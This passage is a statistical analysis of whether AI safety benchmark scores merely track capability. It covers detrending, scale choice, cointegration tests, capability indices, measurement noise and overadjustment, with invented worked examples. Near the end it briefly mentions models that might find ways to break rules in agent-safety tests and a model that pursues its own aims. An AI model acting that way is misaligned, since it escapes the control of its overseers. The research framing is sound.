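| Capability score (%) | 19 | 46 | 64 | 76 | 84 |
| Distance from straight trend | −6.8 | +4.2 | +6.2 | +2.2 | −5.8 |

Both scores level off, so both lie below their trend lines at the ends and above them in the middle. This shape is the only thing they share, but it gives the detrended scores a correlation of 0.996. Anyone relying on that correlation would wrongly conclude that capability and safety are almost the same thing.

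Transforming the scores can remove the curve. Taking the logarithm of the failure rates makes both series exactly straight, so nothing remains to correlate once the time trend is removed. A more common choice is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 95% to 97.5%. In this example, the logit makes the safety scores nearly straight but leaves the capability scores about as curved as before. An analyst with real scores doesn't know in advance which transformation is right.

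No transformation helps once models reach the maximum score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored the maximum of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with updated prompts, and on its 2024 predecessor. The new prompts were harder for most other models, but a filter in front of these two had blocked every attack prompt. The scores therefore can't show any differences between the models themselves, and the logit of 1.00 is infinite.

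The choice of scale can change the leading factor's share more than removing the date trend does. In Zhu's data, before any adjustment for date, that share rose from 74.5% to 91.8% with a logit transformation and to 94.5% with ranks. Removing the date trend changed it by only 14.9 points.

A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no choice of scale is really correct. On this view, a benchmark can tell us that one model is better than another but not by how much. Ten points may represent a small step in ability at one end of a test and a huge one at the other. Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks, assumes that scores depend on capability through an S-shaped curve:

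score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The logistic curve makes the capability gap between scores of 27% and 50% equal to the gap between 50% and 73%, but this equality comes from assuming that curve. Other curves can fit the same data equally well and would give different gaps.

Detrending needs a scale with meaningful units, because a residual is the distance between a score and the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 on three of the four measures it examined. A single straight line fitted to such a measure would leave the oldest and newest models above the trend and those in between below it. Any safety score with a similar bend would then appear to follow capability even after detrending. The post suggests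 that some of the acceleration comes from the tests, since newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. Whatever the cause, an analyst has to choose the shape of the trend before removing it. A flexible curve fits better, but with ten models it may also remove much of the variation the analyst wanted to study.

Ranks avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the models, but they depend on how many models are released. The post gives the example of a developer that releases a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one. The final model is equally good in both cases, but its rank rises by a hundred places instead of one. Likewise, in a panel of models, a few months with many releases would count for more than a year with few.

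Units also affect comparisons of how fast capability and safety grow. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares the first and newest models in several families by the code they write. Every family improved on the study's main measure of code that both works and is secure. The study adds that models become safer in proportion to their capability only if security grows faster than functionality. Google's models gained the most in security but didn't meet that condition. This check is useful, but a score that starts closer to its ceiling has less room to grow, so it will tend to grow more slowly.

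### What detrending throws away

Frisch and Waugh used sugar to illustrate the main drawback of detrending. Suppose sugar consumption rises over many years. If the cause is a growing population, an economist who wants to know how people respond to prices should remove the trend. But if people are buying more because sugar has become steadily cheaper, the trend is the effect the economist wants to measure, and removing it leaves only the response to short-term price changes. When the trends are straight lines, no calculation can distinguish the two cases. Adding date to the regression doesn't help, since that is the same method as detrending.

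Removing the time trend can also remove the effect of safety work. Suppose a developer expands its safety team by the same amount each year, and this adds 2 points to the safety score with each model generation. The team's work then raises the score by 18 points between the first generation and the tenth. Because the rise is steady, subtracting a linear trend removes all 18 points, and the remaining variation shows no sign of the work that produced the gain.

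A high correlation after detrending therefore doesn't mean that capability produced most of the rise in safety. Suppose capability rises by 5 points per generation plus noise, each point of capability adds 0.1 points of safety, and steady safety work adds another 1.5 points per generation. Safety then rises by an average of 2 points per generation, and capability contributes 0.5 of them. Yet the partial correlation with date held fixed is exactly 1, because every departure from the safety trend comes from capability. The partial correlation measures how closely the departures match and doesn't depend on the size of the trend.

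The slope b is more useful here. In the example it is 0.1, and multiplying it by capability's 5-point rise gives the correct half a point. The remaining 1.5 points appear as the effect of date. But date covers everything else that changed steadily, including newer training data and changes in the test, so an analyst can't credit all 1.5 points to safety work. The calculation also assumes that each point of capability's long-run rise has the same effect as a point of departure from its trend.

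That assumption can also fail in a way that hides capability's effect. If a model family's true capability grows along a straight line, any departures from that line in its measured scores are only measurement error. Those errors will be unrelated to safety, so the partial correlation will be about zero even if capability produced the entire rise in safety scores.

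## Can cointegration tests settle the matter?

Subtracting a time trend also removes any link that works through the trend. Economists have cointegration tests, which keep the long-run movement and check whether two series that drift over time stay close together. This matches the last sense of "track" in the opening section, in which safety and capability may diverge for a while but the gap closes again.

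No published study seems to have applied a cointegration test to AI benchmark scores. The main obstacle is that there are far too few model generations. Even with unlimited data, the test would answer only part of the question.

### A gap that keeps closing

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, give household income and spending as an example. Both can wander a long way over the decades, but they don't drift far apart. The definition covers series that wander themselves but whose changes are stationary, of which a random walk is the simplest case. Two such series are cointegrated if some choice of b makes a combination of them stationary. For AI models the combination would be

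gap = safety − a − b × capability

where b is the long-run slope and a sets the average gap to zero. A stationary gap has a limited variance and often crosses zero. Most pairs of wandering series have no such b, because combining two random walks normally gives another series that wanders.

The analyst first uses a unit-root test to check that each series wanders. This test regresses a series' changes on its previous level. If high values tend to precede falls and low values tend to precede rises, the series returns to a mean. If the previous level makes no difference, the series has a unit root, so the effect of a shock never fades.

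The cointegration test itself has two steps. The first is to regress safety on capability and keep the residuals, which are estimates of the gap. The second is to test the residuals for a unit root with the regression

change in gap = −θ × previous gap + error

Here θ is the share of the gap that closes in one generation. If θ is zero, the gap wanders and the two series aren't cointegrated. The analyst divides the estimate of θ by its standard error and concludes that the series are cointegrated if this ratio is large enough.

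An ordinary one-sided test would use a threshold of about 1.6. Engle and Granger simulated unrelated random walks and found that a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 3.37 with 100 observations. The threshold is higher partly because the first step chooses a and b to make the residuals as small as possible, which makes the residuals of even unrelated series seem to return to zero. Shorter series need an even higher threshold, and *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests* (MacKinnon, 2010) provides formulas for any length. Engle and Granger recommend an augmented version of the test, which adds past changes in the residuals to the second regression to allow for more complicated patterns and has a threshold of 3.17 with 100 observations.

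They tried the method on 138 quarters of American consumption and income. The ratio was 4.3 in the simple test and 3.1 in the augmented test they recommend, and that second result was borderline even though this is a textbook case. Wages and prices showed no sign of cointegration over thirty years of monthly data.

### The error-correction equation

If two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must respond to the gap, or nothing would close it. The error-correction equation describes this response. For safety (S) and capability (C) in generation t, a simple version is

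ΔSₜ = k + m ΔCₜ − λ(Sₜ₋₁ − a − b Cₜ₋₁) + error

ΔSₜ and ΔCₜ are the changes in safety and capability since the previous generation. The constant k allows for steady drift, and m is the immediate effect of a change in capability. The bracketed term is the previous generation's gap, and λ is the share of that gap that safety closes in one generation.

Suppose b is 0.5, m is 0.2, λ is 0.25 and k is zero. Capability rises by 8 points and stays there. Safety eventually rises by 4 points, but it gains only 1.6 at first, which leaves a gap of 2.4. The gap closes by a quarter, or 0.6 points, in the next generation and by 0.45 points in the one after. An analyst who compared only the immediate changes would estimate a slope of 0.2, less than half the long-run slope of 0.5.

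A second equation, with the change in capability on the left, tests whether capability also responds to the gap. In Engle and Granger's data, changes in consumption closed about 14% of the gap each quarter, while income showed no clear response. For AI models, capability might respond if a developer held back stronger models until its safeguards had caught up.

### Three invented model families

The table follows three invented families with the same capability scores. In each, safety equals 30 + 0.5 × capability + the gap. The gap keeps returning to zero in the first (tied) family and wanders in the second. The third has the same gaps as the first, except that new safety training adds a permanent 8 points from the sixth generation on.

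| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20 | 26 | 30 | 38 | 40 | 48 | 50 | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Tied: gap | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Tied: safety | 42 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 48 | 55 | 54 | 59 | 65 | 63 |
| Wandering: gap | 0 | +2 | +3 | +5 | +4 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Wandering: safety | 40 | 45 | 48 | 54 | 54 | 56 | 54 | 56 | 61 | 61 |
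| Lasting gain: gap | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | +9 | +7 | +8 | +10 | +6 |
| Lasting gain: safety | 42 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 48 | 63 | 62 | 67 | 73 | 71 |

An analyst wouldn't know the gaps and would have to estimate them from the scores. The simple two-step test gives these results:

| Family | Correlation of safety with capability | Estimated slope b | Test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.98 | 0.49 | 5.9 |
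| Wandering | 0.94 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Lasting gain | 0.97 | 0.70 | 3.1 |

The correlations hardly distinguish the families, but only the tied family's test ratio passes the threshold. In the family with the lasting gain, the estimated slope is 0.70 instead of the true 0.5. The safety training came while capability was rising, so the slope on capability includes part of the training's effect.

If the analyst allows for a jump at the sixth generation, the estimated slope falls to 0.44 and the estimated jump is 9.6 points, both fairly close to the true values. The ratio rises to 5.0.

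### What each result would mean

Finding cointegration would show that safety scores don't drift from capability for long, but not that capability produces them. Safety work or scale could also explain the relationship if it grows in step with capability, no matter how many model generations the data cover.

If safety and capability scores aren't cointegrated, safety scores have a lasting drift that capability scores don't account for. That rules out the strongest claim, that capability alone determines the long-run course of safety scores, at least if the relation between them is linear and doesn't change. But the drift need not come from safety work, because new attack methods, different training text or a change of grader could also push safety scores up or down for several generations.

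Engle and Granger point out that wages and prices might be cointegrated once a third series, such as productivity, is included. Likewise, safety might have a stable relation to the combination of capability and safety work, but not to capability alone.

The Danish statistician Søren Johansen devised the standard method for several series. It puts them all into one system and regresses their changes on their previous levels:

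ΔXₜ = Π Xₜ₋₁ + past changes + error

X is the list of series and Π is a table of coefficients. If every entry in Π is zero, the levels don't affect the changes and there is no long-run relationship. Otherwise, the rank of Π, which is the number of independent rows in it, is the number of separate long-run relationships. The method also doesn't require choosing which series goes on the left of the regression.

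However, it needs even more data. With three series, a constant for each and one set of past changes, the system has 21 coefficients to estimate, and ten generations provide only 24 usable changes. *Largevars* (2025), which presents software for systems with many series, reports that the usual approximation for Johansen's test already performs poorly with ten series and 100 observations. The analyst would also need a measure of safety work.

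Fixed trends cause a different problem because they can make unrelated scores look tied. In the earlier ten-generation example, capability and safety had unrelated trends of 5 and 2 points per generation. Yet safety − 0.4 × capability has no trend, because 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 0, so only noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 points remains. With enough generations, the two-step test would tend to report a tie between these scores. The preliminary check for wandering matters for this reason, but ten scores are too few for it.

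### Looking for a lasting gain

A lasting gain from safety work would appear as a shift in the long-run relation, as in the third invented family. An ordinary cointegration test often fails to detect a relation that shifts in this way. Gregory and Hansen (1996), in *Tests for Cointegration in Models with Regime and Trend Shifts*, therefore allow the relation to change once, at an unknown date. The level can jump, and in the more flexible versions the slope and the time trend can change too.

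Their procedure tries every break date in the middle 70% of the series, runs the cointegration test for each, and keeps the result most favourable to cointegration. Testing so many dates makes it easier to find cointegration by luck, so the threshold has to be higher. It is 5.50 in the most flexible version with one explanatory series. *Tests for cointegration with two unknown regime shifts* extends the approach to two breaks.

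Passing the test doesn't prove that a shift happened, because a relationship that never changed can also pass. To check for a shift, Gregory and Hansen recommend a separate test that assumes a stable relationship and looks for evidence against it. Finding a shift also wouldn't show what caused it. If a developer introduced a new training method and a new jailbreak filter in the same generation, the test couldn't show which one caused the jump.

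The most flexible version estimates three coefficients before the break and three after it. Three coefficients can fit three models exactly, so each side needs at least four. With ten generations, the break could therefore come only after the fourth, fifth or sixth. Gregory and Hansen based their thresholds on simulated series of 50 to 300 observations.

### How many generations the test needs

Engle and Granger also simulated pairs that really were cointegrated, to see how often the tests would detect the tie at the 5% level. All the series had 100 observations:

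| Share of the gap left after one step | Simple test | Augmented test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 80% | 59% | 31% |

In another set of simulations, whose changes depended on earlier changes, the augmented test did better, detecting 61% and 90% of the ties.

They give no figures for shorter series, but a rough formula shows what to expect. If a share ρ of the gap is left after each generation and there are n generations, the test ratio is typically about

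√(n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.8 this gives 3.3, close to the threshold of 3.37, which fits the simulated detection rate of 59%. Other values are much less encouraging:

| Share of the gap left after one generation | 6 generations | 10 generations | 40 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
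| 90% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

With ten generations, the ratio would typically fall short of the threshold even for a gap that closes completely by the next generation. The invented tied family passed because its gap tended to overshoot zero, which made the ratio unusually large. With forty generations, the test would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting a gap that halves each generation, but it would not reliably detect one that closes slowly.

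A failure to find cointegration in a single model family would therefore provide almost no evidence that safety no longer follows capability, because that result is likely whether or not the two move together in the long run.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families on the same five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Three generations are too few for any cointegration test. A regression with a constant and a slope leaves only one degree of freedom, so the capability scores alone determine the pattern of the residuals, apart from its size and sign.

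Waiting for more generations would take decades. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which covers eight leading developers, reports a median of 2.57 to 4.75 months between successive improvements in a developer's best score on a benchmark. At that pace, 100 observations would take 21 to 40 years, and no benchmark is likely to remain useful for that long.

### Applying the test to real scores

An analyst could get a longer series by following the strongest model at each date, whichever company made it. Epoch AI lists 23 such models from March 2023 to June 2026, split into one series for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for other models. Fourteen are from OpenAI and the rest are from Google and Anthropic, so a change in safety from one model to the next would often be a difference between companies. Also, a model joins a series only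 by beating the previous best, so capability can never fall within a series, whereas a random walk can fall.

The time between successive models is also irregular, ranging from 16 to 352 days within the two series. If a gap halved every six months, about 94% of it would be left after 16 days and 26% after 352 days, but the test assumes that the same percentage is left from each model to the next.

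Many steps are small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. The last two models on the list, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, differ by 0.8 points on the capability index, but the 90% interval for each is about six points wide.

Safety scores can't exceed 100%, while Epoch AI's capability index has no upper limit. Once a model family reaches the top of a safety test, further capability gains raise the index but not the safety score. Cointegration then breaks down, even if capability caused the entire earlier rise in safety scores.

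Krakauer notes that benchmarks reach their ceilings at different times, so the set of informative tests keeps changing. An analyst who joins an old safety benchmark to its replacement has to decide how to convert scores from one to the other. An error in that conversion creates a jump at the changeover that looks exactly like a lasting gain or loss in safety.

The arrival of reasoning models brought another break. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest models gained 6 capability points a year before it and 14 a year afterwards. If a safety score had risen by 3 points a year throughout, it would have gained 0.5 points per capability point before the break and about 0.2 after it. A test for shifts could detect this change, and an analyst might mistake it for a decline in safety work, even though the safety score kept rising at the same rate.

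The date of the break isn't certain either. Epoch AI got the best fit by using separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration in April 2024. Breaks also complicate the preliminary check because they are easy to confuse with unit roots, as *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains. A steady series with one sudden jump can look like a random walk.

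An analyst with so few scores would also have a lot of freedom in how to run the test, and those choices can greatly change the result. In a dispute about migration to the United States, *US labor market conditions and migration* (2025) re-examined a reported link that had a test ratio of 18.8. It ran the test in twelve reasonable ways, varying the use of logarithms, the number of past changes included, the treatment of trends and which series went on the left side of the regression. The ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.1, and only one was significant at the 5% level.

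Differencing the scores before running the test is a more basic mistake. *Why Bahar and Hausmann Tell Us Nothing About Venezuelan Migration Flows* (2025) shows that if an analyst runs the two-step test on the changes in two unrelated random walks, it will almost always find cointegration when the series are long enough. The changes are already stationary, so the residuals are too, which is why the test has to use the original scores.

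### Pooling several families

Panel tests combine many short series, such as one for each developer's model family. Skrobotov (2024), in *Panel Data Unit Root testing*, reviews panel tests for unit roots, including some that suit short series and some that allow for structural breaks. Panel cointegration tests apply the same idea to the gaps between two series. Eight families with ten generations each would supply 80 observations. If half of each gap closed in every generation, the rough formula would give a ratio of 5.2, compared with 1.8 for a single family. Panel tests have different thresholds, but the gain in power could be large.

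That calculation treats the families as independent, but developers copy each other's methods and use much of the same public text, and several adopted reasoning within a few months of each other. If the shocks to any two families have a correlation of r, then k families provide roughly as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r²) independent ones. At r = 0.5, eight families count as about three. Some panel tests adjust for shared shocks, but they have to estimate those shocks from the same few scores.

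The simplest way to pool the families also assumes a single slope b for all of them, which looks doubtful because the July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks found opposite correlations at different developers. More flexible tests let each family have its own slope but require estimating more coefficients. The null hypothesis in many of these tests is that no family is cointegrated, so a significant result shows only that safety follows capability in at least one family, without identifying which.

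## How well can capability be held constant?

Detrending and cointegration tests both need a capability score for each model. A more direct approach, comparing models of equal capability to see whether the newer ones are safer, also needs one. If the score is inaccurate, the models being compared aren't equally capable, and a difference in capability can look like a difference in safety.

The 2024 safetywashing study combined twelve benchmarks into its capability score, and the July 2026 audit averaged MMLU and GPQA. Both approaches require every model to take the same tests, which works badly for models released years apart. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while recent models get nearly everything right on many older tests.

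### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this problem by using overlapping benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has one number, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. The S-shaped curve from the discussion of detrending turns these three numbers into an expected score, which is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

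Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, those scores put the third model 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, and the new model is 3 units more capable than the old one, even though they have no test in common.

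Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The scores can't determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. They therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to zero and its slope to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses 41 benchmarks.

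Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty to show how much slopes can differ. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35. The current version of the index also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so an analyst can compare the index with release date without having built in a relationship between them. The index also predicts the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, although this result comes from outside its own benchmarks. In the 2025 data, the index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

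Models with the same index value may still differ in capability. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open models do so more aggressively. An open model would then be less capable than a closed model with the same index value. If capability helps on a safety test, the open model would do worse on it, and readers would wrongly blame its developer's safety training.

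*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of an index point depends on modelling assumptions. This matters less for holding capability constant, because two models with the same index value are equal in any units. It does matter when an analyst fits a straight line relating safety to the index.

### Is one number enough?

In most datasets, a single factor accounts for much of the variation in capability scores. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in Zhu's data. In random data of the same size, its share would exceed about 15% only one time in twenty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. However, both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard,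 so their agreement adds little evidence.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its collection. The correlation was almost as high between tests in different fields, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests in the same field (0.79). But a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. A strong general factor across all models therefore may not describe models of similar ability equally well, and those are the models an analyst wants to match. Krakauer's detrended scores suggest that much of the correlation remains, but he had only 19 models.

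A dominant factor may also have more than one explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, developers might improve safety alongside these abilities, and safety would then correlate with general capability even if no capability made a model safer.

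The post finds slight evidence for the contingent view. In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half of the variance, and a second was borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on the second are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

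Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar pattern with separate indices for the two fields, although the gap in mathematics was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A Claude model and a GPT model with the same general index may therefore differ in skill at the tasks in an agent-safety test. If the test takes place in a software project, the model that is better at programming might avoid more accidents, or it might find more ways to break the rules.

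Studies disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites studies that found three and eight, and notes that the answer depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. As a more practical test, he predicted each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors had no advantage when he used methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. A single index therefore misses only a little, at least for predicting other capability benchmarks.

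Some abilities may be almost unrelated to general capability as standard benchmarks measure it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, but their scores on abstract puzzles in image form correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the second figure is very uncertain.

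Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. After he adjusted each task for size, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

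Kearns then fitted a model that includes size explicitly and uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and he concludes that the single factor was illusory. But a model with the curves and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the result seems to come more from the switch to curves than from the adjustment for size. The lower correlations are better evidence of the effect of size, and they suggest that it explains some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it.

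### What a noisy measure leaves behind

Suppose one number does describe general capability, but the available measure of it is noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models. Adjusting for an unreliable measure removes only part of capability's influence, and the rest can be mistaken for safety progress.

In a hypothetical panel of models, safety depends only on capability. True capability has a correlation of 0.9 with both safety and release date, so safety and release date have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Newer models are safer only because they are more capable, so the partial correlation between safety and release date, adjusting for true capability, would be zero.

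If the measure of capability has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with safety and with date falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × √0.8, or about 0.805. The product of the two is 0.648, and the partial correlation between safety and date becomes

(0.81 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648) ≈ 0.46.

Newer models now seem safer than older ones of equal capability, although no safety work has had any effect. The false correlation grows as the measure gets worse:

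| Reliability of the capability measure | Correlation left between safety and date |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 |

If capability made models less safe, with a correlation of −0.9, the error would go in the opposite direction. At a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation would be −0.46, so newer models would seem to have become less safe at the same level of capability.

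Testing more models makes the problem worse. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.46 would pass the usual significance test about half the time, and with 100 it would nearly always pass. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that one trait predicts an outcome over and above a related trait. In the paper's simulations, the rate of false findings was highest with large samples and moderate reliability, and sometimes approached 100%.

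The last part of that result may not apply here. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) concludes that the apparent peak at moderate reliability is an artefact, using a derivation that lets the two measures differ in reliability. Release dates contain almost no error, so in the table the false correlation grows as the capability measure gets noisier. If the analyst replaced date with a measure of safety work that was exactly as noisy as the capability measure, the false correlation would peak at about 0.42, when both reliabilities were a little above 0.5. With noisier measures it would shrink, because a very noisy measure of safety work correlates with hardly anything.

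A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for some of the measures in use. If k tests have an average correlation r with each other, and everything specific to one test counts as noise, the reliability of their average is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If two tests have the 0.73 correlation that Epoch AI found typical, their average would have a reliability of 0.84. If that figure holds for MMLU and GPQA, adjusting for their average in the invented panel would leave a false correlation of 0.40. The twelve benchmarks in the 2024 study have an average correlation of 0.675, which gives their average a reliability of 0.96. Adjusting for that average would leave a false correlation of 0.14.

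The reliability of Epoch AI's index depends on which models an analyst compares. Recent models have 90% intervals about six points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. In a panel whose index values have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 1 − 1.8²/10², or 0.97. In a panel of similar models with a standard deviation of 4 points, it is only about 0.8. Restricting the panel to models of nearly equal capability makes them easier to compare, but the remaining differences in the index become less reliable.

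An index can also measure general capability precisely but miss the ability that a safety test requires, which affects the adjustment in the same way as noise. Epoch AI reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.96 between its index and individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90, even though the index includes those benchmarks. If the ability required by a safety test had the median correlation with the index, the index would account for 81% (0.90²) of the variation in that ability.

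An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it. In the example, dividing 0.648 by 0.8 restores 0.81, and the false correlation disappears. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat true capability as an unobserved quantity that several tests measure imperfectly. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed reliability. In the example, assuming 0.9 would leave a correlation of 0.32, and assuming 0.75 would give −0.40, falsely suggesting that newer models are less safe than older models of equal capability.

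### When adjustment removes a real gain

Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. Suppose safety training teaches a model to work out what users really want, so that it recognises more disguised requests for harmful help. This better comprehension also raises the model's capability score. An analyst who holds capability constant will credit the safety gain from better comprehension to capability, although the safety training caused it.

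Epidemiologists call this overadjustment bias. *Not always towards the null* (2026) explains that it arises when researchers adjust for a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. *How Dangerous Is Obesity* gives the example of studies that compare the death rates of obese and other people while holding diabetes and heart disease constant. Obesity makes both diseases more common, so these studies leave out some of the main ways it kills. A review by Flegal and colleagues judged 34 of 97 such studies possibly over-adjusted.

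Suppose safety training raises a model's capability score by 4 points, each point of capability adds 1.25 points of safety, and the training adds another 2 points directly. The total gain is

1.25 × 4 + 2 = 7 points,

but an analyst who adjusts for capability will find only 2. If the training worked entirely through understanding, the analyst would find no effect at all.

The error can also exaggerate the gain. If the training added 6 points of safety directly but made the model slightly worse at other tasks, its capability score might fall by 2 points, which would lower its safety score by 2.5. The total gain would then be 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 points, but the adjusted figure would be 6.

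Whether to adjust a safety score for capability depends on why capability rose. If it rose because the developer used more compute, capability is a confounder, and failing to adjust for it overstates the effect of the safety training. If the safety training itself raised capability, adjusting understates that effect. Usually both will have happened, and the finished model's scores don't show how much each contributed.

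A capability score from before the safety training would help, because the training can't have affected it. Outsiders can get such scores for open models if the developer also releases the version without safety training. For most closed models, they have only the finished product's score, which the training may have affected. That score is also noisy. When capability helps safety, the noise pushes the estimate in the opposite direction from the error caused by the training, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

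### Does safety gained through capability count?

Even with a perfect adjustment for capability, people would still disagree about what counts as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues hold that developers should claim such progress only when it goes beyond what greater capability would bring. Others reply that a model that harms fewer people is safer, whatever the reason.

The case for counting only differential progress is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so problems that shrink as capability grows need no special effort, as adamk and colleagues argued. Counting progress on those problems as safety work may draw money and attention away from problems that don't shrink.

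Another reason is that capability raises the stakes, which is the point of Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide. The important measure is therefore how safe models are by the time they have dangerous abilities. Suppose a new model fails on 1% of risky requests instead of 4%, but each failure does ten times as much harm. Expected harm then rises from 4 to 10 units per hundred requests. The lower failure rate is a real improvement, but it doesn't make up for the greater harm per failure. Reaching that level of capability sooner also leaves less time to prepare for it.

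One argument against subtracting the safety gains that come from general capability is that it would understate how much better off users are. Someone who gets correct advice about a drug interaction is protected whether the model learned it from safety training or from a larger training set. Many of the harms AI causes today are mistakes, like the unsafe advice from the weakest models in HearsayBench, and more capable models often make fewer of them.

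Safety work can also be hard to separate from capability work. Training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as less harmful, and a model that resists manipulation is more valuable to customers. A rule that rewards safety gains only when capability is unchanged could lead researchers to reject a method that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability in favour of one that barely improves either.

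Leaders of some AI companies go further and argue that safety research needs more capable models. A study posted on a forum tested this claim on 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model rated how much each one's central result depended on access to the most capable models of its time. Only 13 results (2.7%) required such access, while stronger models helped with another 157 (32.9%). Among the most cited quarter, the shares were 7.3% and 47.9%.

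The ratings are rough. When the study's author rated ten papers by hand, five ratings matched the model's and the other five differed by one level on a four-level scale. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends most on the newest models. Still, the results suggest that capable models often help safety research but that most of it doesn't have to wait for them. This weakens one argument for treating progress in capability as progress in safety, but it doesn't show whether a more capable model behaves more safely.

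Much of the disagreement is about which harms matter most. Greater capability should reduce unintentional mistakes, so the raw score is a good measure of that risk. It is a much worse measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, or from a model that pursues its own aims, because greater capability can make both more dangerous.

The two ways of counting also suit different decisions. A hospital choosing between two models for the same task should compare their total failure rates and the harm each kind of failure could do. It has no reason to subtract the part of the improvement that came from capability. A foundation deciding which safety research to fund should care about differential progress, since its money adds little where larger models would solve the problem anyway. A developer deciding whether to expand its safety team needs to know the total gain from the team's work, including any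 that came through better understanding.

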